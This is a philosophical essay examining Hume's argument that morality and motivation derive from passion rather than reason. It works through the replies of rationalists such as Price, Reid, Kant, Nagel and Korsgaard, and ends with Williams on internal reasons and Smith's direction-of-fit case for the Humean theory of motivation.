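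Hume argues briefly at 3.1.1.10 that being laudable is not the same as being reasonable. Actions can be laudable or blameable, but they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable because, like passions, they represent nothing. A rationalist will reply that people who call an action reasonable mean that there is good reason to do it, not that it is true. Hume could answer, as Hutcheson did with his regress of ends, that such reasons end when we reach what a person wants for its own sake. But this is a different argument, and it does not depend on the fact that actions represent nothing.

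The influence of moral judgements is also weaker evidence for Hume's conclusion than it looks. Pigden compares moral teaching with signs that say "Danger: High Voltage". The signs would be pointless if they did not influence people, but they influence us only because we want to stay alive. Moral judgements may likewise influence us only because most of us want to do what is right, a desire that parents work to instil. To rule this out, Hume has to show that moral judgements move people without a separate desire, and Pigden finds no argument for that in the *Treatise*.

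Cohon raises a related doubt about the step from an inactive principle to an active one. Arithmetic alone cannot make the merchant pay his debts, but it can produce the total, which leads him to pay because he wants to settle. Hume would say that the total is not active by itself, whereas morals are. This reply saves the step, but it depends entirely on the unproved claim that morals move us by themselves.

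Michael Smith, a contemporary philosopher, offers the best defence of that claim. He says that good people care directly about their friends, their children and being honest, and not because they have a general desire to do whatever is right, which he regards as a kind of fetish. Pigden, a member of Amnesty International, answers by imagining two appeals on successive nights. He gladly writes a letter for a prisoner he admires, but he writes for a man whose opinions disgust him only because he wants to do the right thing. Pigden seems to have the stronger argument. Smith may be right that such a desire is not the whole of virtue, but it is common enough to explain much of the influence that Hume observed.

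### People who judge and are not moved

Anna, as first described, remembers her promise, agrees that it binds her, and does not care. She could not exist if moral judgements always moved people, but Hume said only that people are "often" governed by their duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the influence need not be decisive. That accounts for a man who feels the pull of a promise and breaks it because he would rather go fishing, but not for Anna, who feels no pull.

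If moral judgements move people often but not always, Hume's conclusion doesn't follow for all of them. Anna's judgement could be a product of reason even if her neighbour's is not. Pigden therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation, though he goes on to reject it. On this version, moral opinions often move people and the products of reason never do, and the best explanation is that moral opinions are a different kind of thing. But cases like Anna's support a competing explanation, that a moral judgement is an ordinary belief and moves those who want to do right.

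Hume has a better reply in his account of moral judgement. "To have the sense of virtue", he wrote, is nothing but to feel a particular kind of satisfaction at the sight of a character (3.1.2.3). Anna may know which actions people condemn, and use the word "wrong" correctly, without feeling any disapproval herself, much as a colour-blind driver knows that the top light is red. Cohon describes interpretations on which Hume distinguished the feeling of disapproval, which moves us, from the belief that something is bad, which may not.

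This reply limits the argument from influence. If Anna's belief can exist without the feeling, the argument does not show where the belief comes from, and she may well have reached it by reasoning about how other people react. Hume could accept this, but he would add that nobody could reason about which actions people disapprove of if nobody had ever disapproved of anything.

Hume even used the possibility of unmoved people against Clarke, who thought that the fitness of actions ought to direct every rational will, including God's. Hume argued that it is one thing to know virtue and another to conform the will to it, so Clarke has to prove that perceiving fitness would necessarily move every well-disposed mind (3.1.1.22). But we learn what causes what only by experience, so nobody can prove this in advance. This argument is consistent with Hume's claim that morals influence us, because he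 offered that claim as an observation about human beings. However, he cannot also say that someone like Anna is inconceivable.

### The sapling and the oak

Since Hume admitted that reasoning can prompt passions, a rationalist could still argue that we discover by reason that an action is wrong, and that this discovery prompts an aversion. Hume replied that the judgements which prompt passions are about ordinary facts, and that mistakes about these are innocent. A man who mistakes a nasty fruit for a delicious one, and then chooses the wrong way to reach it, has made two errors but is no worse a person for them (3.1.1.12). A rationalist who says that what makes someone guilty is a mistake about what is right assumes that there is already a right and wrong to be mistaken about (3.1.1.14).

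Clarke would happily agree that there is. Pigden therefore accuses the Humean of begging the question. Hume's proof that reason does not move us began by dividing all reasoning into two kinds, and moral reasoning was on neither list. Christine Korsgaard has pressed a similar objection about reasoning over what to do. Hume needs to show independently that reason has no moral truths to find, and he tries to do so in the rest of the section:

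1. If reason alone discovered vice, vice would have to be either a relation that we can demonstrate or a matter of fact that we can infer (3.1.1.18).
2. Vice is not a demonstrable relation (3.1.1.19–25).
3. Vice is not a matter of fact that we can infer (3.1.1.26).
4. So reason alone does not discover vice.

John Locke had suggested that people could demonstrate morality as they do mathematics. His example, which Mattey quotes, was that where there is no property there is no injustice. This is certain enough if injustice means violating a right to property, but it does not explain why anyone should respect property. Hume thought we can demonstrate only four relations: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four hold between lifeless objects, so if vice consisted in any of them, lifeless objects could be vicious. He challenged anyone who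 had another relation in mind to name it and to show that it holds only between a mind and things outside it.

He then gave the example of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops the parent tree and kills it (3.1.1.24). A child who murders his parent stands in the same relation to his victim, since each destroys what gave it existence, but nobody blames the sapling. A natural objection is that the sapling, unlike the child, did not choose to kill. Hume answered that the child's will only causes the killing and does not change the relations.

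This argument overlooks a difference between the child and the tree. The child knows that his victim is his parent and intends him to die. Knowing and intending are relations between a mind and something outside it, which is the kind of relation Hume asked for, and no tree can stand in them. Pomona College's *Hume on Reason and Morality* (2023), a set of course notes, also suggests that Hume's opponents probably meant something different by "reasoning" than the comparisons on his list. The best Humean response is to concede that the tree does not stand in all the same relations and to ask what the additional ones prove. We can know that a son killed his father, knew who he was, and meant to do it. Judging that this was wrong is a further step, and the rationalist still has to explain how reason gets us there.

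Hume's other example is incest, which people condemn among human beings but not among animals (3.1.1.25). Someone might say that animals are innocent because they lack the reason to see that incest is wrong. Hume called this circular, because the act must already be wrong before reason can perceive that it is, and so it must be wrong in animals too, even though they do not know it. He thought this argument "entirely decisive". But a rationalist can reply that only beings able to consider reasons have duties. The ability to reason may then be a condition of having a duty without being what makes the act wrong. We do not blame a baby for breaking a vase, but we do not infer that an adult's wrongdoing consists in perceiving that the act is wrong.

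### Looking for the vice in a murder

To show that vice is not a matter of fact, Hume asked his reader to examine a wilful murder "in all lights" (3.1.1.26). He said the reader would find passions, motives, acts of will and thoughts, but would find the vice only by looking inward and noticing a feeling of disapproval. That feeling is also a fact, he said, but we feel it rather than infer it, and it is in us, not in the murder.

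This argument is persuasive against someone who thinks we infer the wickedness of a murder as we infer the cause of a fire, but less so against Clarke, who never claimed that wickedness was one more item at the scene. Someone who sees the victim's suffering and the killer's indifference to it may also say that he is seeing the vice. Hume would reply that a person who felt nothing could recognize both facts and still have no notion of vice. His theory predicts this, but a rationalist need not accept it as an observation.

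Hume went on to say that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that your nature gives you a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes moral judgements reports about the speaker, so two people who disagree about a murder would not be contradicting each other. Cohon lists several other readings. Some philosophers think Hume took moral judgements to express feelings and state no facts. Others think he took them to mean that an action tends to cause disapproval in a suitable observer. Pigden supports the second kind of reading because Hume compared virtue and vice with colours and heat. "This rose is red" can be true even if redness depends on how people see, and "this action is vicious" could be true in the same way.

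### Is and ought

Hume ends the section with a complaint about every system of morality he had read. The author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", then without warning uses "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence (3.1.1.27). Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wanted authors to explain how they could deduce it from entirely different relations. He thought that attention to this point would overturn all the "vulgar systems" of morality.

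According to Cohon, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is. The English philosopher R. M. Hare called this Hume's Law. In Anna's case, it does not follow from "she promised" and "the plants will die without water" that she ought to water them, unless we add that people ought to keep their promises. The law helps expose premises that an author has left out, but it does little to refute Clarke, who could add the missing premise and say that reason perceives it directly. As Francis Snare noticed, Hume would also have to assume that no purely factual statement is itself an evaluation.

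On other, more limited readings, Hume may have meant only that we cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning from facts, because we need feelings of approval and disapproval to have the ideas at all. Someone who already has those feelings could then infer that a trait is a virtue from the fact that it is useful and that people approve of useful traits. Hume often drew such inferences himself, so the limited reading fits his practice better. It also fits the paragraph's last words, which are about whether reason perceives the distinction between vice and virtue.

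### What Hume put in reason's place

Hume concluded that if we do not learn what is virtuous through reason, we must learn it from an impression (3.1.2.1). The impression of virtue is agreeable and that of vice is uneasy. As with beauty and tastes, our approval of a character is the pleasure it gives us, not an inference from that pleasure.

Hume saw that this invites the objection he had made with the oak, since wine also gives pleasure but nobody thinks it virtuous. He answered that there are many kinds of pleasure. Good wine and good music both please us, but we do not call the wine harmonious. The moral kind arises only when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest" (3.1.2.4). We can respect an enemy's courage even when it harms us, just as a person with a good ear can admit that his enemy sings well. Later in Book 3 Hume added that we correct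 our feelings by taking a common point of view, so that we do not rate a distant person's kindness below a neighbour's merely because we feel it less.

The Pomona notes raise a difficulty for this account. Hume wrote that in feeling a certain kind of pleasure at somebody's character "we in effect feel that it is virtuous". That sounds as if the pleasure represents the character as being a certain way, but Hume had said that such impressions represent nothing. His best reply is that the pleasure is only a response to the character, and that we afterwards form an idea of the pleasure and use it to think of the character as virtuous. That thought, rather than the pleasure, can be true or false. A man who is fooled into admiring a swindler's honesty has a false belief about the swindler, and his approval will normally fade once he learns the truth. Hume would say of this approval what he said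 of the longing for the fruit, that it depended on a mistake but was not itself a mistake.

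## The rationalist reply that reason can set and judge ends

Hutcheson and Hume followed Locke in denying that reason produces any simple ideas. Richard Price (1723–1791), a Welsh minister who defended Clarke's side of the dispute, attacked this view in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). He held that the understanding produces some simple ideas. We know that a colour differs from a sound, but neither sight nor hearing perceives both, so neither can have given us the idea of difference. Price said the same about the idea of a cause. He agreed with Hume that our senses show us only one event following another. Hume inferred that the idea of a necessary connection comes from a feeling, while Price inferred that it comes from the understanding.

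Price thought that "right" and "wrong" are also ideas of the understanding. Hutcheson had said that a rationalist who calls fitness a simple idea has already admitted a moral sense, and Price's theory gives the rationalist a reply. It does not prove rationalism true, because the understanding might give us the idea of difference while "right" still comes from a sense, as "sweet" does. Price asked his readers to notice whether their idea of right is more like the ideas they get from sensation or those they get from understanding. Hume had also asked his readers to look inward when he discussed the murder, and he expected them to find a feeling.

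Price believed reason moves us too. He found it inconceivable that people could know they ought to do something and have no motive to do it. This makes him an internalist in the sense Christine Korsgaard defines in *Kant's Analysis of Obligation* (1989), someone who thinks that anyone who accepts a moral judgment must have some motive to act on it. Price even thought reason could replace some passions. Parents would not need parental affection, he said, if they understood well enough the reasons for looking after their children and were virtuous enough always to act on them.

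In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) called a principle of action, or motive, rational if only a being with reason could have it. He named two, regard for one's good on the whole and regard for duty. An animal goes after whatever attracts it most at the moment. To think of her good on the whole, a person has to remember what she enjoyed and what she regretted, compare them, and look ahead. Reid thought that only a being with reason can form this idea, and that nobody can form it without wanting what is good for her on the whole. A man who refuses a bribe because taking it would be base is not calculating his own advantage, so Reid treated duty separately.

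Hume and Reid may differ partly in their choice of words. Hume had listed a general appetite for good among the calm passions, and Reid complained that Hume called every motive a passion, which makes it unsurprising that reason should serve the passions. But they also disagree about whether it is unreasonable to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good. Hume said that this preference is not contrary to reason. Reid said that everyone judges it unreasonable to give up a greater good for a smaller one merely because the smaller one is nearer. Reid was right about how people talk, though Hume could call this the loose way of speaking that he had already allowed.

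Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) claimed that pure reason can be practical, meaning that reason can by itself determine what a person wills, without relying on any desire she happens to have. It does so through a moral law, which is to act only on principles that one could will everyone to act on. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it breaks this law, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises. Kant thought that obeying the law still involves feeling and desire. According to Walschots (2024), in *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation*, he thought that recognising the law produces a feeling of respect, which in turn produces a desire, so that the desire has its source in reason. Kant called our awareness of the law a "fact of reason", and said that human reason cannot explain how a law can directly determine the will.

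### Desires that come from reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel also argued that desires can follow from reasons, but he did not rely on Kant's theory of the mind. Nagel granted that whenever people act intentionally, we can say they wanted to do what they did. But he distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we have because of something we have considered. For example, a hungry man who finds his refrigerator empty comes to want to go to the shop. A Humean can accept this example, because the new desire depends on the man's hunger. But Nagel thought that some motivated desires do not depend on any other desire.

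Nagel's main case is prudence. Suppose a woman has just eaten a large lunch on Saturday. She knows she will be hungry on Sunday, when the shops are shut, so she buys bread. A Humean will trace her desire to buy it to another desire she has now, a general wish to satisfy her future wants. Nagel replied that we may be ascribing this wish to her only because she acts prudently. If the thought of Sunday's hunger is enough to move her, it follows trivially that she wants to provide for Sunday, but not that she had this desire beforehand or that the thought moved her only because she had it.

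A comparison with inference supports Nagel's view. Someone who believes that the shops shut on Sundays and that tomorrow is Sunday concludes that they will be shut tomorrow. He presumably also believes that the conclusion follows, but he does not need that belief as an extra premise. If he did, he would need another premise to connect that one with the conclusion, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. Nagel thought that a prudent person likewise reasons in accordance with a principle without needing a desire to follow it.

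Nagel also argued that present desires give the wrong account of what we have reason to do. Someone may now want to do something next year that he knows he will by then have neither the desire nor any reason to do. If his reasons came from his present desires, he would have a reason to prepare for it anyway. And if the woman did not care now about Sunday, she would have no reason to buy bread. Nagel held instead that if she will have a reason to eat on Sunday, she already has a reason to make it possible. He thought that anyone unmoved by this fails to see the present as just one time among others in their life. In the second half of the book, he argued similarly that selfish people fail to see themselves as just one person among others.

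This goes beyond Pigden's point about Hobbes and geometry. Pigden allowed that Hobbes had an unusual disposition, whereas Nagel thinks that being moved by one's future interests is part of being rational. If Nagel is right, a woman who foresees her hunger and does not care has something wrong with her desires even though all her beliefs are true, a possibility Hume denied.

Nagel's argument about what we have reason to do will persuade only people who already think that imprudence is irrational, and Hume did not. Nagel's argument about whether desire or reasoning comes first is harder to resist, because someone's wanting to act doesn't show that a desire started her reasoning. But a desire may still have started it. Some people know as much as others about their future but care much less about it, and a Humean can explain this by a difference in their desires. Michael Smith pointed out in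 reply to Nagel that a motivated desire is still a desire.

### Doubts about motives and doubts about ends

Even if a rationalist could prove that reason requires prudence or honesty, Hume could still answer, as he answered Clarke, that people might know this and remain unmoved. Korsgaard, in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), argued that this defence has no force of its own. She distinguished two doubts. Content scepticism is doubt about whether reason by itself gives any guidance on what to do. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason by itself can move anyone to do it. She claimed that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism, and her argument runs as follows:

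1. A consideration is a reason for action only if it can motivate people insofar as they are rational.
2. People are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop a consideration from moving them.
3. So a consideration may be a reason for someone even though it fails to move her.
4. So people's failure to respond to a supposed requirement of reason does not show that it is not one. A sceptic has to argue that reason does not require it, and this is content scepticism.

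Anna's indifference to her promise is therefore not evidence that she lacks a reason to keep it. Korsgaard compared reasons for action with good arguments, which also fail to convince people who are not thinking rationally. Nobody concludes from this that the arguments are bad, or looks for a special mechanism to explain how they convince everyone else.

Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that this begs the question. A good argument only has to produce a belief, but a reason for action has to move the body, and Korsgaard does not say how pure reason does this. Russell imagines someone who claims that cold flames exist and can set fire to things. When asked how, this person replies that anything the flames fail to ignite is not flammable, and that damp or some other obstacle will explain each failure. The reply explains the failures but not how a cold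 flame could ever burn anything. Humeans can answer the corresponding question about reasons by saying that desires supply the force.

Russell is right that step 1 cannot show that pure reason has any effect on people. If a rationalist proved that honesty is a requirement of some kind, but this requirement moved nobody, then by step 1 it would not be a reason for action. But Humeans also have little more to say when asked why wanting an end and knowing the means should move a person to take the means. They can answer only that this is what desires do. Their advantage is that everybody has seen desires do this, while the dispute is over whether anyone has ever acted from pure reason.

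### Failing to take the means

Hume allowed for unreasonable actions only when they rest on false beliefs. Korsgaard objected that people can also fail to take means to their ends that they know to be sufficient and easily available, which she called "true irrationality". Knowing how to work out the means is not enough to prevent this, because we can imagine a creature that reasons perfectly about causes and effects but never acts on its conclusions.

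In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard describes Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He has no secret wish to die young, but he refuses them because needles horrify him. Hume would say that Howard's horror is stronger than his desire for a long life. On Hume's view, Howard makes no mistake if he understands the consequences, though most people would call him irrational.

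This creates a dilemma for a Humean who thinks that reason tells us to pursue what we want. If reason requires people to take the means to their ends, the requirement cannot come from a desire, because a desire to take the means to one's ends would be another end to which the requirement would have to apply. So at least one standard of practical reason does not depend on what anyone wants, and *Against All Reason?* sets out the worry that there is then no principled ground for excluding others. But if reason does not require this, Humeans cannot call Howard irrational, and it is hard to see why wanting something should give anyone a reason to act.

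A Humean might seek a middle way by saying that a person's end is whatever she is most strongly inclined to pursue. But then she will always take what she believes to be the means to it, and nobody could ever break the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates this worry with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what would happen anyway and has no authority over his subjects, even though they never disobey him.

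*The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* tries to show that people can break a Humean rule. It distinguishes a desire's lasting strength from the force it exerts at a given moment. A vivid sight or thought can give a desire far more force than its lasting strength warrants, and a person may then act against what she wants more. Howard is irrational by this standard if his desire to live has more lasting strength but the sight of a needle overwhelms it. This explains how people can fail to meet the standard, but not why lasting strength should be the standard. If Howard ought to follow the lasting strengths of his desires even while his fear is moving him the other way, the Humean has accepted a requirement after all.

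*Against All Reason?* suggests instead that Humeans can do without the requirement. It argues that a requirement to take the means to our ends would have to be one that people can violate but can reasonably be expected to meet, and that no version is both. For example, people can violate a rule to take whatever means will in fact work, but we cannot reasonably expect someone to follow it when she does not know what will work. Howard seems to be a counterexample, since he knows what will work and we do expect him to do it. To deny that he is one, a Humean has to say that Howard does not really have a long life as his end, or at least not while he is looking at the needle.

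Accepting the requirement looks less damaging to Humeans than the dilemma suggests. It concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, and on one common reading Howard could also meet it by giving up his hope of a long life. A Humean can accept one standard of coherence for ends and means and still deny that reason favours some ends over others, just as someone can require people's beliefs to be consistent without requiring any particular belief.

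Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this position is unstable. She claimed that nobody is required to take the means to an end unless there are also principles that determine which ends to adopt. She thought that if an end is only something a person happens to want, nothing follows about what he ought to do. This seems too strong. A burglar who plans to enter by an upstairs window, knows that he needs a ladder, and sets out without one has failed by his own standards, and we can say so without supposing that any principle favours burglary.

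### A Hume who accepts no practical reason

The dilemma is a problem for Hume himself only if he thought that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. In *Was Hume a Humean?*, Elijah Millgram (1995) notes that philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that practical reasoning consists only in finding ways to satisfy the desires we already have. This use is fairly recent. When Aurel Kolnai criticised the same view some years earlier, he attributed it to Aristotle. Millgram argues that Hume did not hold this view, because Hume thought there was no such thing as practical reasoning.

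Hume's text supports this reading well. He wrote that passions, volitions and actions cannot be "either contrary or conformable to reason" (3.1.1.9). If no action can conform to reason, then taking the means to one's end does not conform to it either. When Hume says that we stop wanting to do something once we find that it will not get us what we were after, he may only be describing how our minds work, as he might describe one idea leading to another. On this reading, Howard does not act contrary to reason, but a man who has the injections because he wants to live does not act in conformity with it either.

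This makes Hume consistent. He escapes Korsgaard's dilemma because he never claimed that desires give people reasons. But then he gives no support to people who say that a rational person is one who efficiently satisfies her desires, whatever they are. They need their own argument for that standard.

### Gin and petrol

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) offered a less severe alternative in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). He agreed with Hume that a person's reasons depend on his motives, but thought they also depend on how well he reasons. Williams distinguished two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the statement is false if the person has no motive that the action would serve, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever his motives are.

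On the simplest internal theory, a man has a reason to do whatever will satisfy one of his desires. Williams rejected this because desires can depend on false beliefs. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. We can explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, and given his belief he is acting rationally. But Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, when he only thinks he has one. A person may also have a reason without knowing it, if some fact he hasn't learned bears closely enough on what he wants.

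Williams used the term "subjective motivational set" for everything that can move a person to act. It includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as desires in the ordinary sense, and none of it has to be selfish. He also thought that deliberation involves much more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. People work out how to fit several aims together, perhaps by pursuing one before another, and when their aims conflict they consider which matters most to them. Imagination can also change the aims themselves. Someone who pictures in detail what he has been looking forward to may stop wanting it, or he may form a new desire.

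Williams accepted that this makes it unclear where rational deliberation ends and something more like conversion begins. He saw this vagueness as an advantage, because we are often equally unsure whether someone has a reason. But he thought deliberation must start from motives the person already has. If a man needs medicine but has no interest in his health, holds no false beliefs about it, and could not come to care by deliberating, he has no internal reason to take it. Williams added that we rarely know all this about anyone. When we insist that such a man has a reason, we are often assuming that deep down he must want to be well.

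His argument against external reasons uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life.

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
2. An external reason would hold whatever Owen's motives were, so the mere fact that he had one could not explain his enlisting. His believing that he had one might.
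3. If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would gain a motive that he now lacks.
4. He would have to gain it by deliberating correctly. It would not be enough for his family's speeches to stir him into it.
5. But he has to deliberate from the motives he has. If these could lead him to the army, he would already have an internal reason to join, and if they cannot, he has nothing else to start from.

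Williams concluded that statements about external reasons are very probably either false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. He thought we can still tell people that they are cruel, selfish or imprudent, but that it is "bluff" to suggest that they are irrational once we have given up any claim about where their own motives could lead them.

### Where Williams and Korsgaard part

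Williams and Korsgaard agree that a reason must be able to move someone who deliberates well, and that deliberating well involves more than finding means to ends. They disagree about step 5. According to Russell, Korsgaard objected that Williams assumes without argument that a person's motivational set contains only ends and desires. This is not quite fair, because Williams included much else in it. But she also suggested that every rational being's set might include a capacity to respond to principles of pure reason. If it does, those principles give everyone internal reasons, and Kant could accept Williams's requirement.

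Williams had considered a similar suggestion, that every rational person is disposed to do whatever there is reason to do. He replied that this only postpones the problem. If believing that there is a reason to enlist means believing that one would want to enlist if one deliberated rationally, we still need to know how that belief could be true of Owen. This reply works against a view that posits only a disposition to follow reasons. It works less well against a Kantian who can state the principle, for example that we should not act in a way we could not will for everyone. Someone who applied that test would not have to begin by asking what he would want if he were rational.

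The disagreement is therefore about what correct deliberation includes. Williams denied that we can define rationality so that what it is rational for someone to do does not depend at all on his existing motives. Korsgaard thinks we can if there are principles that lead every rational person to the same conclusion, whatever she wanted at the outset. This supports her claim that doubts about motivation come down to doubts about content, but *Skepticism about Practical Reason* leaves open whether there are any such principles.

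One can also challenge Williams's use of the word "correct". *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether his view fails on its own terms because it relies on the idea of a rationally sound route from a person's motives to an action. Williams corrects the belief of the man who mistakes petrol for gin without asking whether he cares about the truth. A Kantian can ask why this standard should apply to everyone when moral standards do not. Williams answered in a later essay, *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts right, but we cannot assume that everyone has an interest in morality. This is plausible, since a man who wants gin needs to know what is in the bottle, whether or not he cares about keeping promises.

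For Williams, whether Anna has a reason to water the tomatoes depends on whether she would be moved to do it if she thought about it properly. If she pictured her neighbour coming home to a row of dead plants and found that she minded, she already had a reason. If no such thought would move her, she is inconsiderate but has no reason to water them. Korsgaard would allow that Anna might have a reason even then, because her failure to be moved might be a fault in how she responds to reasons.

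## The modern Humean argument from direction of fit

Hume said that a passion copies nothing and so cannot be true or false. Philosophers who want to keep his conclusion without his theory of copies usually start from a story in *Intention* (1957), by the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he cannot correct it by changing the word on his list to "margarine", whereas the detective can correct his record by making that change.

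Anscombe was comparing a record with an intention, or with an order if the man's wife wrote the list. Later philosophers applied the contrast to belief and desire and called it a difference in "direction of fit", a phrase J. L. Austin had used in 1953 for a different distinction. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, quotes the well-known statement of the contrast between belief and desire in Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979), which Platts gave without endorsing it. According to this statement, beliefs aim at the truth, falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, and we should change our beliefs to fit the world. Desires aim at realisation, a mismatch with the world is not in itself a failing in a desire, and, "crudely", we should change the world to fit our desires. John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), described the difference in terms of what is responsible for a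 mismatch. When a belief does not match the world, the belief is at fault and changing it corrects the situation, whereas when a desire does not match the world, the world is "so to speak" at fault and changing the desire corrects nothing.

Anscombe's shopping story fits intention better than desire. The shopper whose purchases don't match his list has made a mistake, but when a woman wants sunshine on Saturday and gets rain, nobody has. Anscombe also limited her claim to cases where the mismatch between the list and the purchases is the only mistake. A list can be bad in other ways; if the man's daughter is allergic to milk, he should not have written "butter" on it. So the story supports the claim that a desire is not mistaken merely because it is unfulfilled, but it leaves open whether a desire could be mistaken for some other reason.

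### Smith's argument

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used direction of fit to argue that nobody acts without a desire, and he developed the argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He concluded that a person's motivating reason to φ consists of a desire to ψ and a belief that she would ψ if she were to φ. For example, Martin's motivating reason to pull down a sash consists of a desire to shut the window and a belief that pulling down the sash would shut it. Smith added that the desire and the belief must be "appropriately related", because someone could have both and never connect them.

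*How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis critical of Smith, quotes the three premises from which he derived the need for a desire:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state with which the world must fit.
3. To be in a state with which the world must fit is to desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire.

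The thesis objects to premise 1 if "goal" means a state of affairs that the person is trying to bring about. A guest who leaves a party because the host has insulted him is reacting to something that has already happened. He need not be trying to avoid further insults. A Humean can reply that the guest's goal was to leave, and the thesis allows that people can want to do something for its own sake. But in this sense, the guest had a goal only in that he left on purpose. Premise 1 is then hard to deny, and we have to ask whether doing something on purpose requires a desire in any interesting sense.

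Platts had already raised this question, saying that we often do things because we think them desirable, without apparently desiring to do them. In an example from G. F. Schueler, a man goes to a committee meeting on a sunny Friday afternoon with no desire to go. If Humeans mean that he feels a desire to go, they seem to be wrong. If they mean only that he goes intentionally, they are right, but their theory is trivial. Hume's calm passions raised the same difficulty.

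Smith answered the charge of falsity by denying that people always feel their desires. A father wants his children to do well even when he doesn't feel that desire. Smith also imagined John, who prefers a newspaper stand with mirrors. John sincerely denies that he wants to look at himself, but he stops preferring the stand once the mirrors are gone. These examples show that a desire is not simply a feeling. To answer the charge of emptiness, Smith also had to say what a desire is, which he did by defining direction of fit.

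### Seeing that the window is open

Smith defined the two directions of fit by what tends to happen to a belief or desire when the person has a perception "with the content that not p", where p is whatever the person believes or desires. The belief tends to go out of existence, while the desire tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about that p.

Clara believes that the window is shut, and Martin wants it to be shut. They both then see that it is open. Clara's belief tends to disappear, while Martin's desire tends to remain, and he is disposed to get up and pull down the sash. The belief and the desire have the same content, so their content cannot explain this difference. To act on his desire, Martin also relies on a belief that the sash will move. If he found it nailed in place, that belief would tend to disappear, but he might still want the window shut.

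Unlike Platts and Searle, Smith does not use words such as "should" or "fault". Law explains that Smith avoided them because he planned to use belief and desire to analyse judgements about what people ought to do, and the analysis would otherwise have been circular. The definition is therefore of limited use in deciding whether desires can be criticised. Martin's desire would tend to persist when he saw the open window, even if the room were filling with gas and shutting the window would kill him. That tendency does not settle whether he is right to have the desire. If Smith's argument succeeds, it supports the Humean theory of motivation, but not Hume's other claim, that no intrinsic desire can be contrary to reason.

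### What the argument shows against Nagel

Nagel thought that a prudent woman's desire to buy bread for tomorrow need not come from any earlier desire. Smith could accept this and still say that her desire to buy bread is part of what moves her, because it gives her a goal.

Smith also made a stronger claim in another paper, *Reason and Desire*. Wiest, writing in the student journal *Aporia*, quotes him as saying that whatever motivates a motivated desire must itself embody one of the person's goals. He thought no belief could do this, because "beliefs are not the right kind of state to embody the having of goals". If he is right, the thought of tomorrow's hunger can make the woman want bread only because she already has some other desire.

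This does not follow from the premises about motivating reasons. Those premises concern what people do for a purpose, and people do not usually have a purpose in acquiring a desire. Pigden's television viewer was not pursuing a goal when the news about the fridge made him want a beer, and the woman's belief about tomorrow might produce her desire for bread in the same way. So Smith's argument supports the claim that action requires a desire, but not Sinhababu's further claim that people can reason their way to new desires only from old ones. Nagel cared more about the further claim. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in the same journal nine months after Smith's article, objected in general terms that Smith had not brought out the central issue between the two sides and that his arguments did not settle it for the Humeans.

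### Besires

Even the claim about action needs a fourth premise, that no single state has both directions of fit. Suppose Clara believes she ought to shut the window, and this belief gets her out of her chair. Without the fourth premise, her belief might also be a desire by Smith's definition. The British philosopher J. E. J. Altham called a state that would have both directions of fit a "besire".

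The best-known account of such a state is John McDowell's account of how virtuous people see their situations. Suppose a kind man realises that one of his guests is shy and easily hurt. On McDowell's view, he does not need a separate desire to be gentle with her, because he understands her situation in a way that already moves him. Somebody who is not moved may know the same facts about her, but does not fully appreciate what it means to be shy and sensitive. The kind man's understanding can be accurate or inaccurate, like a belief, and it moves him to act, as a desire does.

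Smith called the idea of a state with both directions of fit "just plain incoherent". A state that was both a belief that p and a desire that p would have to tend both to disappear and to endure when the person had a perception that not p. But the kind man's state does not have to be like this. He believes that the situation calls for gentleness, and he is moved to be gentle. If he notices that he has spoken harshly, he has no reason to give up the belief, and he may try harder to be gentle. Law cites Margaret Little's argument that a single state may have two contents, each with a different direction of fit. Smith therefore needs another objection to besires of this kind.

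Smith argued that a person can keep a moral judgement while losing the motivation that normally goes with it. For example, a woman who has visited her elderly father every week because she thinks she ought to might become severely depressed. She still says, apparently sincerely, that she ought to visit him, and can explain why, but she no longer feels moved to go. If her judgement and her motivation had been one state, she could not have lost one and kept the other. Smith concluded that they were two states even before she became depressed, a belief and a desire.

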